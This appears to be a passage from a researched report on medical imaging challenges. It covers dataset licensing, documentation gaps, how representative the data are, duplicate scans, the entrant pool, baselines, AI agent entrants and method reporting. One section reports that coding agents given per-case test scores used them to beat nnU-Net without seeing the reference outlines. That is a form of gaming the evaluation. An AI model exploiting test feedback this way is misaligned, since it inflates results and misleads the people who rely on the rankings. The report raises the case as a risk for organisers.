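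Reinke and colleagues could interpret the licensing information for 398 tasks and found at least one inconsistency in 80% of them. They sorted the problems into three groups, and a task could fall into more than one.

Unclear licence conditions, which affected 43% of these tasks, may be legal but leave users unsure what they may do. An example is the no-derivatives (ND) clause, present in 18%. Developers routinely rotate, crop or stretch training images to add variety, and nobody has settled whether the altered images, or the trained system, count as altered versions of the data.

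Organisers of pseudo-open datasets (20%) present the data as open but add conditions that contradict this. In some tasks, the licence allows anyone to use the images, but users must still request them from the organisers. If the doctoral student who handled requests has left the university, users may be unable to get the data.

Possibly non-compliant cases (38%) may break the law or the licence, most often because different sources gave different licences for the same dataset. A company might read on the website that commercial use is allowed and never see the paper that forbids it. For 16% of the tasks, the observers found no licence, which by default means the owner reserves all rights.

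The 80% figure includes some mild problems. The most frequent, in 33% of tasks, was requiring users to register before downloading data under a restrictive licence, which Reinke and colleagues say can be legally sound. The 38% with possible breaches are more worrying, although the team relied on public documents and did not determine how a court would rule.

Reinke and colleagues suggest that conferences require clear, standardised licences when they review challenge proposals. Their results indicate that this would not be enough, because only 40% of peer-reviewed challenges used the licence that the conference chairs had approved. Someone would also have to check the licence when the data are released.

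Researchers have found similar problems outside challenges. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025) reviews 146 brain-imaging datasets and reports that anyone can download 46 of them, while another 62 require a user agreement. A third of the 146 have no stated licence.

### What organisers leave undocumented

Researchers with access to a dataset and permission to use it can still misuse it if nobody has explained how the organisers made it. Reinke and colleagues checked how many tasks gave the necessary information.

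| Information | Share of tasks that give it | What a later user needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| How the organisers split the data | 19%, in sufficient detail | Repeating the split and keeping each patient on one side of it |
| Imaging device, such as the scanner type | 57% | Testing whether a system depends on one machine |
| Criteria for selecting cases | 51% | Seeing which kinds of patients are missing |
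| Instructions to the annotators | 40%, in full | Annotating new cases in the same way |
| Disagreement between or within annotators | 26% | Judging how small a difference in scores means anything |
| Patients' sex | 30% | Comparing results for men and women |
| Patients' ages | 5%, in sufficient detail | Comparing results across age groups |

The missing description of the split harms later comparisons most, as Ivchenko's experiment illustrates. Without a patient identifier for each image, even a careful author cannot ensure that no patient appears in both the training and test sets. Of the ten most cited medical datasets that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues examined, only six had such identifiers in their original sources.

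### Whom the images represent

Many challenges test systems on patients from a single hospital. In the data of Reinke and colleagues, the median task used images from one centre and two imaging devices. The mean was six centres because a few tasks drew on very many, in one case 500. When all the images come from one hospital, the ranking may favour a system that happens to suit that hospital's scanners. Some systems that do well on such a test do badly at new hospitals.

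A few countries also supplied the images for most tasks. The United States supplied data for 70% of tasks, China for 16% and Germany for 13%. African countries supplied data for 1.0% and South American countries for 1.3%. Reinke and colleagues calculated that North America's share of tasks was 15.9 times its share of the world's population.

This ratio is somewhat inflated because a task with scans from both Boston and Munich counts once for North America and once for Europe. The continents' shares of tasks therefore add up to 184%, while their shares of the population add up to 100%. Rescaling the task shares to 100% gives North America a ratio of about 8.7. The imbalance remains large, and Africa, with 17% of the world's people, has about half a percent of the rescaled total.

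For types of scan, the team compared challenges with medical practice. In 2016, American health systems carried out 139 MRI scans, 428 CT scans and 495 ultrasound examinations for every 1,000 older adults per year. MRI therefore made up 13.1% of the three together. Among the challenge tasks that used one of these types, MRI had 58.0%, which gives

$$\frac{58.0}{13.1} \approx 4.4$$

Ultrasound had 7.3% of the tasks but 46.6% of the examinations, a ratio of 0.16. Reinke and colleagues call the comparison illustrative, since it covers one country and three types of scan and leaves out X-rays. It also measures only how often doctors use each type of scan, and a type that is hard to read may deserve more research than its share of examinations. But MRI scanners are expensive, so challenges built around them are least relevant to places that rely on ultrasound and X-ray.

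Organisers mostly use the images they can get. Reinke and colleagues suggest that 30% of tasks concern the brain because researchers in that field have long shared their scans. In *Project Imaging-X*, Tang, Deng and colleagues (2026) catalogued more than 1,000 open medical datasets released between 2000 and 2025, many from challenge sites. They found that most were small and narrow in purpose, and that they were unevenly spread across organs and types of scan. Of the 146 brain-imaging datasets in the 2025 review, 69 included American centres and 9 included Chinese ones.

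### Copies that drift from the original

Anyone can upload a dataset to Kaggle or to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and many people upload copies of challenge data. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues traced the images of the ISIC challenges of 2016 to 2020, in which entrants had to detect melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. The official website holds 38 GB of data, but in May 2024 Kaggle held 640 datasets related to ISIC, totalling 2.35 TB, about 60 times as much. Some uploaders had cropped the images or added annotations, and several versions with about 13,000 downloads each did not include the original source or the licence.

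Copies of other datasets had similar faults. Kaggle had 350 datasets related to BraTS. A dataset titled "ACDC lung" contained heart scans, because a heart challenge and a lung cancer challenge share the abbreviation ACDC. One uploader of breast X-rays described the copy as just a backup. Sourget and colleagues found papers that cited Kaggle backups as if they were the originals, though the backups often lacked the original licence and patient information.

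Copies affect the comparison because a paper that names "ISIC" may have used any of these versions. Uploaders often keep only the images and diagnoses, which are enough to start training, and drop the patient identifiers. The next user then cannot split the data by patient, and may get an inflated score without being able to tell. People who use a copy without visiting the original website also miss its documentation, such as the errors and updated labels that the organisers of LIDC-IDRI, a collection of lung scans, mark in red on their page.

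Researchers also merge public datasets to get enough images for training, and the same scan can enter a merged collection more than once. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, looked for such duplicates among 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets. They shrank each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 cells and recorded only whether each cell was brighter or darker than the scan's median. The resulting code of 4,096 binary digits stays nearly the same if the file format or contrast changes. They treated two scans as duplicates if their codes differed in at most 100 digits.

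They found 118,487 duplicate pairs, 56,051 of them by this method alone and the rest by adapting it to particular datasets and tracing the data's origins by hand. Removing the extra copies would shrink the collection by 7.2%, a small loss for training, but the copies are spread across 136 of the 253 datasets (counting all datasets from one neuroimaging archive as one). Shared scans connect 107 datasets into a single group, which includes those from two widely used challenges, LiTS on liver tumours and KiTS on kidney tumours.

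Reusing scans across collections can spoil a test. The LiTS scans, for example, also appear in the liver task of the Decathlon and in two other collections that later became part of a larger one, AbdomenAtlas. A researcher who trains a system on AbdomenAtlas and tests it on LiTS may therefore be testing it on scans from its training data, and the overlap is not apparent from the names.

The true overlap is probably larger than the count. Kirchhoff and colleagues checked 5,000 pairs by eye, each made up of a scan and the closest match the search had found for it. Of the 1,000 pairs the method had flagged, 989 were real duplicates, but so were 974 of the 4,000 it had not flagged. Many of these were different reconstructions of the same scan or images taken at different moments after an injection of contrast dye. Hidden test cases avoid this problem only if their images have never appeared in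 another public dataset.

Researchers discover some defects in the original images only after many people have used the data. For example, chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the tube that doctors inserted as treatment. A system can then score well by finding the tube, which would not help a patient who has not been treated yet. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) began a living review, one that is continually updated, to connect datasets with what others later found out about them. Readers can check it for known flaws in the images before relying on a ranking.

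### Reasons for restricting access

Organisers often have good reasons to restrict access, since the images come from patients. Privacy laws usually require them to remove anything that identifies a person, which is harder for scans than for most data. A computer can rebuild a face from an MR scan of the head, so some data owners delete the face before sharing the images. They cannot delete all personal information, because age and sex matter for many diagnoses and for checking whether a system works equally well for everyone. Ethics committees may also approve the use of scans for only one research purpose.

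Restricted data can still support a fair comparison if the rules are clear and lasting. MIMIC-CXR is a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, and *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes a derived version with more than 220,000 examinations. Any researcher may use that version free of charge after signing an agreement to publish the code behind any paper and not to share the data or try to identify patients. Access to the original also requires a training course in research on human subjects. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite MIMIC-CXR as an example of a dataset that follows the FAIR principles, because its archive gives it a permanent identifier and permanent storage. This arrangement serves later researchers better than a free download that has no licence and may disappear. However, the agreement does not prevent all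 copying, and the same researchers found a version on Hugging Face with no documentation.

Organisers may also keep the test answers secret so that nobody can train on them, but then somebody must go on scoring new results for as long as researchers want to use the test. They may delay the release so that they can publish their own paper first. Under the *BIAS* guideline by Maier-Hein and colleagues, they should announce any such embargo and state whether the data needed ethics approval and how entrants and others may use and pass on the images.

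Reinke and colleagues found no information on ethics approval for 35% of the challenge tasks to which it applied, and none on the removal of personal details for 40% of tasks. A user waiting for permission to access the data often cannot tell whether the delay protects patients or is just institutional habit.

### Sending programs to the data

Hospitals can also take part without releasing any images. Algorithm submission already keeps the test images with the organisers, and the same approach can work across several hospitals. Each hospital keeps its scans and reference annotations on its own computers and runs the same programs, which the organisers send in software containers. The hospitals share only the scores. Those that could never publish their images could then contribute cases, so a test might include patients and scanners that public datasets lack.

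Testing systems at the hospitals that hold the scans takes more work than posting files on a website. Every hospital needs suitable computers and someone to run the programs. All of them must also annotate their scans by the same instructions, or a system will lose points at one hospital because of its annotation style. Later researchers can have new systems tested only while the hospitals keep the service going, and they cannot train on the images unless the hospitals agree to run training programs as well. Outsiders also cannot look at the scans, and it was by looking at the images that researchers discovered the chest tubes in the public X-rays.

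The codes that Kirchhoff and colleagues use could partly solve this problem by letting a hospital check whether any of its test cases are already in circulation as training data. The hospital can compute the codes of its own scans and compare them with a public database of about 526,000 codes, without showing anyone the images. The check would miss cropped or flipped scans, because these changes alter the code.

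## Who takes part, and what the field of entrants does to the comparison

Organisers control the images and the scoring but not who enters, so a ranking leaves out any method that no team submitted. It compares the submitted systems as they stood at the deadline. Two teams can pick the same method and finish far apart because one had three months and a computing cluster while the other had two weeks and a shared machine. A method may therefore rank low because the team using it was short of time.

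Results on Kaggle suggest that leaderboards partly rank the people who enter, as well as their systems. In *Stranded Credentials*, Yao (2026) analysed 444,698 individual participations in 214 contests between 2018 and 2025, comparing people only with others who had faced the same task. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, entrants with one medal from the previous year finished 10 to 12 percentile points higher than entrants with none, and recent medals kept most of this predictive value afterwards. The tasks changed from contest to contest, so the medallists must have brought something more general, such as skill, good working habits or free time. But the effect is modest, since an index of past medals explained only about 5% of the variation in results within a contest.

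### The teams at MICCAI 2021

The 2021 survey gives the fullest account of who enters medical contests. Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues (2022) published its complete results separately in *Biomedical image analysis competitions*. They designed it for teams that had submitted a solution to one of the year's 80 tasks at the ISBI and MICCAI conferences. They used the 32 ISBI replies only to improve the questions, then analysed 249 responses from MICCAI, each from the lead developer of a different team. Teams answered before they knew their ranks, so their results could not affect how they described their work.

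The organisers of 20 challenges shared their entrants' addresses, and the median response rate in those challenges was 72%, with a range from 11% to 100%. The organisers of the other 15 passed on a link themselves, so the response rate there is unknown.

Most entrants were academics (86%), and 12% worked in industry. Doctoral students filled in a third of the survey forms and master's students another fifth. For 54% of respondents, it was their first machine-learning competition. The median team had three members, and only 22% of teams included an expert in the subject, such as a doctor (19% if people who entered alone are counted). The experts mostly helped explore the data or design the system, and fewer than a quarter helped work out why it failed on certain cases.

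Teams also put in very different amounts of work. The median team spent 80 working hours developing its method, the middle half spent between 42 and 200, and the extremes were 1 and 5,000. The median team used 267 hours on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train neural networks), and the middle half used between 50 and 720. Across the middle half, labour varied about fivefold and computing about fourteenfold, and the leaderboard doesn't show either.

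The median team decided to submit only 2.5 weeks before the deadline, after about 60 hours of preparation. A quarter of respondents called their equipment a bottleneck, and 32% said they had too little time. The median team using deep learning tried ten combinations of settings. Many systems therefore performed well below what their methods could achieve.

The teams' reasons for entering help to explain this. Respondents could choose several, and 70% chose exchanging knowledge, 65% comparing their own method with others, 52% access to the data, 42% winning and 16% prize money, although some contests offered no prize money. A team that mainly wants to see how its existing method compares has little reason to spend another hundred hours tuning it.

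### Field sizes

The median challenge task from 2018 to 2023 had 12 participating teams, according to Reinke and colleagues, but the number depended heavily on where the task took place.

| Venue | Median teams | Mean | Largest field |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICCAI | 11 | 45 | 3,308 |
| ISBI | 14 | 19 | 62 |
| NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | 19 | 16 | 28 |
| Kaggle | 1,347 | 1,289 | 2,078 |

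A few very large contests raise the mean number of entrants in MICCAI contests to four times the median. A typical MICCAI contest has fewer than twenty teams, while on Kaggle a team in twentieth place has beaten more than a thousand others.

Even a field of 12 may contain only a few different ideas, in which case the comparison gives little information about methods that nobody tried. In the 2021 survey, 94% of the entries used deep learning, and 84% of those built on standard network designs. Eisenmann and colleagues also questioned the organisers, several of whom complained of a lack of variety, with some entries' scores differing only in the fourth decimal place.

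### Who stays out of the ranking

The best existing system is often missing from the leaderboard. Organisers of the 2021 contests credited only 43% of the winners with exceeding the state of the art, which suggests that in many contests a system at least as good had not been entered. Licensing gives companies a particular reason to stay away. In Reinke and colleagues' figures, three types of licence that forbid commercial use made up 44% of the licences on challenge data, and a company that trains its product on such images risks breaking the terms.

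The rules of entry can discourage companies too. At MICCAI 2026, teams in the final phase of CHIMERA-agent, a challenge in which organisers run the entrants' programs, had to write a six-page paper and release their source code under a permissive licence, and they could not retract published results. A company with a product on sale would have had to give its code away and risk a poor public ranking. Some firms do begin in challenges, though. MammoScreen, which US regulators have cleared for reading mammograms, grew out of one.

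The organisers of FOMO26, a 2026 challenge for models pretrained on large image collections, split it into two tracks. In one, all teams pretrain on the same images and release their code, so the ranking compares methods. In the other, teams may use any data and keep their software private, so companies can enter without revealing trade secrets.

Weak entrants tend to disappear before the end. Reinke and colleagues found a median of 2.3 teams in the test phase for each team in the final phase. The loss between registration and submission can be even greater. The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day contest in October 2025 in which people worked with AI tools on data-science problems. It drew more than 400 registrations, but only 29 teams, with 80 members in total, made a successful submission.

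Teams can often tell before the final test that they will do badly. In CHIMERA-agent, teams could make five submissions to a validation set with a live public leaderboard, and then had one attempt at the test set. Teams that did not submit results for the whole test set were left out of the ranking, so a team near the bottom of the validation leaderboard could avoid a low final rank by dropping out. Some teams with promising systems drop out because they run short of time, so the missing entries are not all bad ones.

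A leaderboard can overrate a method that is hard to use, because teams that fail with it drop out. Suppose ten teams try method A, and eight cannot get it to train properly and quit, while the other two score 0.90. Ten more teams use method B, and all of them submit and score 0.85. A ranks above B, but a hospital engineer who picks A has, going by the teams' experience, a one in five chance of getting it to work. Organisers could reveal such cases by publishing how many teams registered, how many submitted to each phase and which methods the missing teams had tried. Eisenmann and colleagues' survey could not show what happened to teams that dropped out, because they aimed it at teams that submitted.

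Organisers may also want to enter their own challenge, although they know the data better than anyone. CHIMERA-agent and EchoRisk, a heart-imaging challenge at the same conference, both applied the example rule from the *BIAS* guideline, which lets the organisers' colleagues enter but keeps them off the leaderboard. This protects the other teams from competitors who may have seen the test cases. It also leaves out of the ranking a group that may have worked on the problem for years, and everyone else at the same institute, including people who never touched the data. Organisers can still show how their own system performed by publishing its score separately, marked as outside the competition.

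Authorship rules also affect who takes part, because half of the teams in the 2021 survey gave co-authorship of the challenge's publication as a reason for entering. If every team that finishes becomes a co-author, even a weak team has a reason to submit, and the ranking includes more low-scoring systems. If only the top five teams become co-authors, a team in eighth place on the provisional leaderboard gains little by finishing.

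EchoRisk allowed at most six people per team, so a laboratory with ten people working on one system would have had to leave four out or enter twice with similar programs. A publication embargo can deter people from entering at all. CHIMERA-agent's entrants could not publish results obtained with its training data until two papers by the organisers had been published. Challenge papers typically take more than a year to appear, which is a long wait for a doctoral student who needs a publication.

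### What a baseline repairs

A ranking does not show whether the field of entrants was strong or weak. Organisers can help readers judge this by running a baseline, a known system that they train and test under the same conditions as the entries. A common choice for segmentation is nnU-Net, a free program that configures a neural network to suit a new dataset. If only two of twelve teams beat nnU-Net, the other ten would have done as well or better by using it. Several organisers reported in 2021 that simple methods of this kind were still beating complicated ones.

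A baseline also keeps a standard method in the ranking even if no team chooses it or other entrants drop out. If two editions of a challenge include the same baseline, they have a common reference point, although a change in the test cases can affect the baseline and the entries differently.

A baseline cannot stand in for a commercial product that stayed away. Organisers can also run a baseline badly, with too little training, which makes every entrant look good. And a system may beat the baseline and still be useless. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used nnU-Net as the baseline on 13 tasks in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*. On one of them, marking narrowed stretches of the heart's arteries in X-ray images, a rival program won with a Dice coefficient of 0.15 against nnU-Net's 0.09. The winner scored below 0.5 on 74% of the outlines, and nnU-Net did so on 94%.

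### AI agents as entrants

AI agents wrote the rival programs in that study. These agents are language models that plan an approach, write and run the code, read the resulting errors and scores, and try again without human help. Researchers can test an agent on a past contest and use the old leaderboard to see where it would have finished.

Agents now do well against human entrants in Kaggle contests. MLE-bench collects 75 past contests and gives an agent the medal its score would have won. By August 2026, *ScienceFlow* (2026), an agent for machine-learning research, had won medals in 54 of the 75, 22 of them gold, counting the best of three runs. Gold medals are harder to win. Across 30 of the contests, an agent listed in *AIRA_2* (2026) won a medal in 79% of its runs but gold in only 17%.

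The value of these medals depends on who entered the original contests. According to *MLE-World* (2026), Kaggle awards gold to the top 10% of teams in fields of fewer than 100, the first ten teams in fields of 100 to 249, and the first ten plus 0.2% of the field in larger contests. In a contest with 1,485 teams, the first 12 receive gold, or the top 0.8%. Under the same rule, a typical medical challenge, with 12 teams, would give gold only to the winner.

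Medical contests proved much harder for the agents of 2025. Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2025), in *ReX-MLE*, gave three agent systems 20 tasks from ten medical imaging competitions, with 24 hours and a powerful GPU for each task. They compared every agent with the ten best human entries, or fewer where the leaderboard was shorter, and calculated its percentile as

$$1 - \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of human entries}}$$

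An agent that finished behind all ten teams had rank 11 and a percentile of 0, even if a hundred weaker teams had also entered. The three systems averaged 4.5%, 9.1% and 12.2%. These figures can't be compared with percentiles on a full Kaggle leaderboard, where an agent also gets credit for beating weak entries. Some raw scores were also poor in absolute terms. On outlining tissue in microscope slides, no agent got above a Dice coefficient of 0.00, while the human reference scored 0.78.

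Kenia and colleagues also ran the agents on medical contests from Kaggle, with and without the winning team's description of its method. The descriptions did not bring the agents up to the human reference scores. In one segmentation contest, where the human reference was 0.948, the best agent scored 0.133 without the description, and all three scored 0.000 with it. Knowing the winning method helped little without the engineering to make it work, and the same is probably true of inexperienced human teams.

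Seven months later, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development*, tested AMID on the same 20 tasks. AMID uses several agents to explore different approaches in parallel, and a separate reviewer checks each result before it counts. With 24 hours and one GPU per task, it reached or passed the human score on four tasks and came close on a fifth, but fell far behind on others. These seven tasks show the range of results, and a perfect score on each is 1.

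| Task | Best agent, 2025 | AMID, 2026 | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding diseased teeth on X-rays | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Outlining cells under a microscope | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Outlining the aorta on CT | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Outlining stroke damage on MRI | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Outlining pancreatic tumours on MRI (first task) | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Classifying brain-artery branches on MRI | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
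| Improving ultrasound images | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

The human and agent scores come from different test cases. The original test sets are still secret, so Kenia and colleagues made new ones from the public training data, which left the agents fewer images to train on. A gap of 0.02 in either direction therefore doesn't show whether humans or agents did better, but gaps of 0.4 or more are too large for these differences to explain.

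Part of AMID's progress came from a better language model. When Liu and colleagues gave the older agent systems the same newer model, one system's score on a tissue-outlining task rose from 0.00 to 0.52, close to AMID's 0.56. On the dental X-rays the older systems still scored 0.08 or less, so how AMID organises its search mattered there.

The agents in Cao and colleagues' November 2026 study were ordinary coding assistants. Given a task description and annotated images, they had to build a segmentation program on a computer without a GPU. For the results given here, they could use the medical-imaging toolkit MONAI, but not a ready-made segmentation framework such as nnU-Net or pretrained networks, and they had no special instructions for medical images. On the nine tasks with two-dimensional images, the best program for each task averaged a Dice coefficient of 0.602, against 0.605 for nnU-Net.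 Picking the best of several runs favours the agents, but even the median run averaged 0.574. On the four tasks with three-dimensional scans, where training needs far more computing, the agents' best neural networks reached 85% of nnU-Net's score.

Familiarity with old contests does not seem to explain these results. On two-dimensional datasets released after the agents' training ended, the median run reached 96% of nnU-Net's score, compared with 92% on older ones. But nnU-Net is a baseline, and a strong human team may beat it by a wide margin.

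The median build took 5.8 hours, and a session with one of the models cost about $2.70. At that price a thousand entries would cost $2,700, so a large field no longer shows that many groups worked on a problem. On the two-dimensional tasks, the weakest single run reached 92% of nnU-Net's score and the best programs reached 99%, so a leaderboard full of agents would separate entries by small margins that chance can easily reverse. Under some ranking rules, extra entries can also change the order of the others. Rules such as CHIMERA-agent's, which require real names and allow one team per person and one test submission, limit the number of entries, but a single entrant can still run fifty agents privately and submit the program that does best on the validation images.

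Many entries will mix human and machine work. In March 2026, a data scientist at NVIDIA won a Kaggle contest by guiding several language models through the work of predicting which customers would leave a telephone company. The winning entry combined 150 models chosen from 850. The rules of ML Marathon, a contest at the University of Wisconsin, call help from coding agents "allowed and expected". Working hours are therefore a poor measure of the effort behind an entry, and organisers who want readers to understand the ranking need to ask teams about their agents and computing budgets.

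Organisers can also use cheap agents as a second baseline. After the 2025 data-science contest closed, the AgentDS organisers scored AI-only entries in the same way as the human ones and estimated where each would have ranked. Running a standard agent with a fixed budget in a medical challenge would show what a few hours of automatic work can achieve, and so which teams had improved on it.

Agents make detailed feedback on test cases riskier. In a further experiment, Cao and colleagues let agents revise their outlines of individual test images. When the agents learned the true Dice coefficient after each attempt, they raised 85% of the failed outlines to 0.5 or better, compared with 30% when they could only look at the images. With this feedback they also beat nnU-Net, averaging 0.790 against 0.765, although they never saw the reference outlines. Organisers who return a score for every submitted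 case would give an agent the same help.

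## What method descriptions add to a comparison

A leaderboard lists each entry's name and score, but the name may reveal little about the method. In the SMILE-UHURA challenge, teams had to mark very small blood vessels on highly detailed MR scans of the brain. Two entries were named after nnU-Net, the self-configuring segmentation program. *SMILE-UHURA Challenge* (2024) gives a median Dice coefficient of 0.787 for one, which placed second among 18 systems (including two baselines). The other had 0.718 and came tenth, below both baselines. With only 11 test subjects, chance may account for some of this gap. But the two teams may also have prepared the scans, trained their models or cleaned up their outputs differently, and the leaderboard doesn't show those differences.

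Readers need method descriptions to know what a ranking compared. These are the texts, papers or code in which teams explain how their systems work and how they trained them. *nnU-Net Revisited* points out that some papers credit a new network design with a high leaderboard place when the team had also combined 20 trained networks, a step that takes a lot of computation and that other entrants had not taken. This practice, called ensembling, usually raises scores whatever the design. Contests have good reason to allow it, since they look for the best result, but a reader who doesn't know which teams did it may credit a design with gains that came from ensembling.

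### Four levels of disclosure

Teams can disclose a system at four levels, which differ in what they let other people do.

| What the team publishes | What a reader can check | What a reader can repeat | What a reader can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | The general type of method | Very little | The idea |
| Paper | The team's reasoning and the settings it mentions | The whole method, with new code and some guesswork | The idea and the settings |
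| Source code | What the program does at every step | Training and testing, given the same data and software versions | Parts of the program |
| Runnable container with the trained system | Whether the program produces the published score | The final run | The whole system, on new images |

Fell, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis*, distinguish three activities that people often call "reproducing" a result. Computational reproducibility means getting the same result by running the original code on the original data. Independent reproducibility means getting the same result on the original data with new code, written from the paper's description. Replicability means reaching the same finding with new code and new data. A reader who has only a written description of a method has to write new code, while a reader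 with the original program can also run it again.

Containers make re-running a program much easier because they include the software it depends on. The organisers of PANDA, a contest in grading prostate cancer from microscope slides, used them to test entries after the contest ended. According to *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, they collected each selected team's script, its trained weights (the numbers a network learns from its training images) and the exact container it had used on Kaggle. They ran the programs on a commercial cloud service and a Finnish computing cluster, with only small changes to get the software to install, and then applied them to further validation images.

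A container also needs instructions. In a 2024 contest in reconstructing three-dimensional ultrasound images, each team submitted a container with a brief description of its method and step-by-step directions for running it. *TUS-REC2024* (2025) reports that two organisers independently tested every container, and that teams could fix and resubmit one that failed, for instance because it read the files in the wrong format. *On the Encapsulation of Medical Imaging AI Algorithms* (2025) describes how platforms now automate much of this work. On grand-challenge.org, which hosts many medical contests, both the entrants' programs and the organisers' scoring programs can run as containers.

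However, a container includes little information about how a team developed its system. A hospital could run the system on a thousand new scans without learning which images the team trained it on or how many other versions the team had tried. A short description of both can be more useful for understanding a ranking than a working program.

### From the 2007 websites to a reporting guideline

The organisers of the 2007 MICCAI workshop published method descriptions alongside the results. As well as the liver contest, the workshop had one in outlining the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. According to NA-MIC's *Evaluation and Comparison of Medical Image Analysis Methods*, a project page from one of the groups involved, both contests continued on websites where visitors could browse the results and read the papers and descriptions. CAUSE07's *Caudate Segmentation Evaluation 2007*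 still offers the same material.

When the website of the SLIVER07 liver contest moved to a new platform in early 2019, some entries arrived without a proper description of the method. Since May of that year, the organisers have checked each entry by hand for a description file or a link to one. The rules of CAMELYON16, a contest in finding breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, required teams to submit a paper explaining their algorithm before their results could appear on the website.

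Readers also need a description of the challenge itself, because a method's score depends on the images and the scoring. In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018), the journal version of the study of 150 challenges, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues listed 53 things a reader should know about a challenge and checked how many of them the websites and papers gave for each task. The median was 62%, the middle half of tasks fell between 51% and 72%, and the extremes were 21% and 92%.

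The organisers almost always gave some of the information, such as the type of scan, and rarely gave the rest.

| Information about the challenge | Share of tasks that reported it, to the end of 2016 |
|---|---|
| Metrics | 96% |
| Number of test cases | 77% |
| What the contest was meant to find out | 38% |
| How the ranking was computed | 36% |
| Imaging device | 25% |
| Why the organisers chose the metrics | 23% |
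| Statistical tests | 6% |

Some items do not apply to every task. For example, only 39% of tasks had a final ranking, so the 36% reporting rate for the ranking method understates how often it was reported where it applied. But in 66% of tasks nobody explained how the experts had made the reference annotations, which every score depends on. Reporting quality differed substantially between tasks that appeared only on websites and those with a published paper, and 43% of the challenges had no paper.

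Reporting seems to have improved since then, though slowly. Reinke and colleagues later found that the imaging device was reported 57% of the time, up from 25%, and full instructions to annotators 40% of the time. The earlier figure for annotator instructions was 34%, but it counted reports that gave only some information on them. The two teams may also have judged completeness differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

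The *BIAS* guideline, whose journal version appeared in 2020, turned the list into a checklist for papers about challenges. Maier-Hein and colleagues modelled it on CONSORT, a checklist that many medical journals require for reports of clinical trials. The BIAS checklist has 42 main items and 79 sub-items. Authors give the page on which each item appears, or "n/a" if it is missing, so reviewers can see what to ask for.

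The guideline calls for a description of the method used by each team covered in the paper. This can be a brief summary with a link to a fuller document. That document should cover the basic method and the settings the team tuned for the contest, and ideally also the running time, the memory and hardware the system needs, and a link to the source code. Organisers should state separately whether their own evaluation code and the teams' programs are available.

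The guideline lets organisers limit a paper to selected teams, such as the top five, if they justify the choice. This keeps a paper on a contest with hundreds of entrants readable, but it leaves out evidence needed to explain why systems succeed. If all five leading teams used the same technique, a reader cannot tell whether it helped them win without knowing how many low-ranked teams also used it.

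### Challenge registration

A description written after a contest can differ from the plan, because the organisers have seen the results by then. Small changes to a metric can reorder the entries, so organisers who choose the metric late may choose the winner, even without meaning to. Medical researchers face the same temptation when they analyse drug trials, which is why they must register them in advance.

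MICCAI introduced challenge registration in 2020. Before an accepted challenge started, its organisers had to publish the complete design on Zenodo, a public repository that gives each document a permanent identifier and keeps earlier versions. They could still change the design if they justified the change to the MICCAI society, and anyone could compare the versions. Maier-Hein and colleagues report that by June 2020, 8 of the 28 challenges had changed the designs they uploaded in April. Most of the changes were to schedules disrupted by the COVID-19 pandemic.

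Registration builds on the proposal form that MICCAI had used since 2018, which organisers could submit only after filling in at least 90% of 40 essential items. The median proposal was 100% complete, compared with 62% in the earlier reports. But a proposal describes only what organisers intend to do, and many later chose a different licence from the one they had proposed.

Teams do not have to register their methods before the test phase, so a team may try 30 versions, submit the one that did best, and describe only that one, with a convincing explanation of why it should work.

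### Whether descriptions explain success

If every team describes its system, a researcher can look for what sets the winners apart. Eisenmann and colleagues did this for the 2021 contests. They extracted more than 100 features of the teams and their systems from their survey. They then linked these features to the final ranks with a statistical model that estimates how each one changes a team's odds of winning, while allowing for differences between contests.

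Examined one at a time, eight features differed significantly between winners and the rest:

- the number of developers on the team
- the time invested before deciding to submit
- the time spent on preparing images and on augmentation (making extra training images by rotating, stretching or otherwise altering the originals)
- the use of a professionally managed GPU cluster
- the general approach to developing the method
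- the type of network
- whether the team considered the contest's metrics when choosing settings
- which augmentations it used

A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A researcher who tests 100 features that have no effect should expect about five significant results. If the tests are independent, there is about a 13% chance of eight or more. After Eisenmann and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, none of the eight features remained significant.

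This does not show that the features are useless, because the survey had replies from only 22 winners, compared with 227 other teams. If 40% of the other teams used a technique, and the researchers corrected for 100 tests by requiring a p-value below 0.0005 (0.05 / 100), roughly 78% of the winners would need to have used it for the difference to count as significant. The survey would therefore miss a technique that gave teams a moderate advantage.

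When the researchers put several features into the model together, the one that separated winners from other teams was having entered in order to win, which was true of 64% of winners and 40% of the others. A reader cannot copy this motivation into a program. It also fits with other differences in how the teams worked. Winners had put in 120 hours before deciding to submit, compared with 56 for other teams. They spent 10% of their development time studying the cases their system got wrong, compared with 5%, and combined networks trained from different random starting points 5.6 times as often.

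Because the main survey reached so few winners, Eisenmann and colleagues surveyed 38 winners separately after the results were out. All 38 had used augmentation, 97% had preprocessed the images and 79% had curated the data, for example by correcting faulty annotations. 63% had trained the network on several related tasks at once, and 61% had split the problem into stages, such as finding an organ first and then outlining the tumour inside it. When asked for general advice, the winners gave their highest ratings to analysing failures, knowing the state of the art and designing the method around the contest's metrics.

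The winners' answers are a useful list of things to try but weak evidence about what causes success. Every winner used augmentation, but so did 85% of all entrants in the main survey, so it can't explain why one team beat another. The winners' survey has no comparison group for most of the other strategies. The winners also knew they had won when they answered, and they rated strategies from a list compiled by researchers who had won several challenges. Most winners recommended including biologists or doctors in a team but had not done so themselves.

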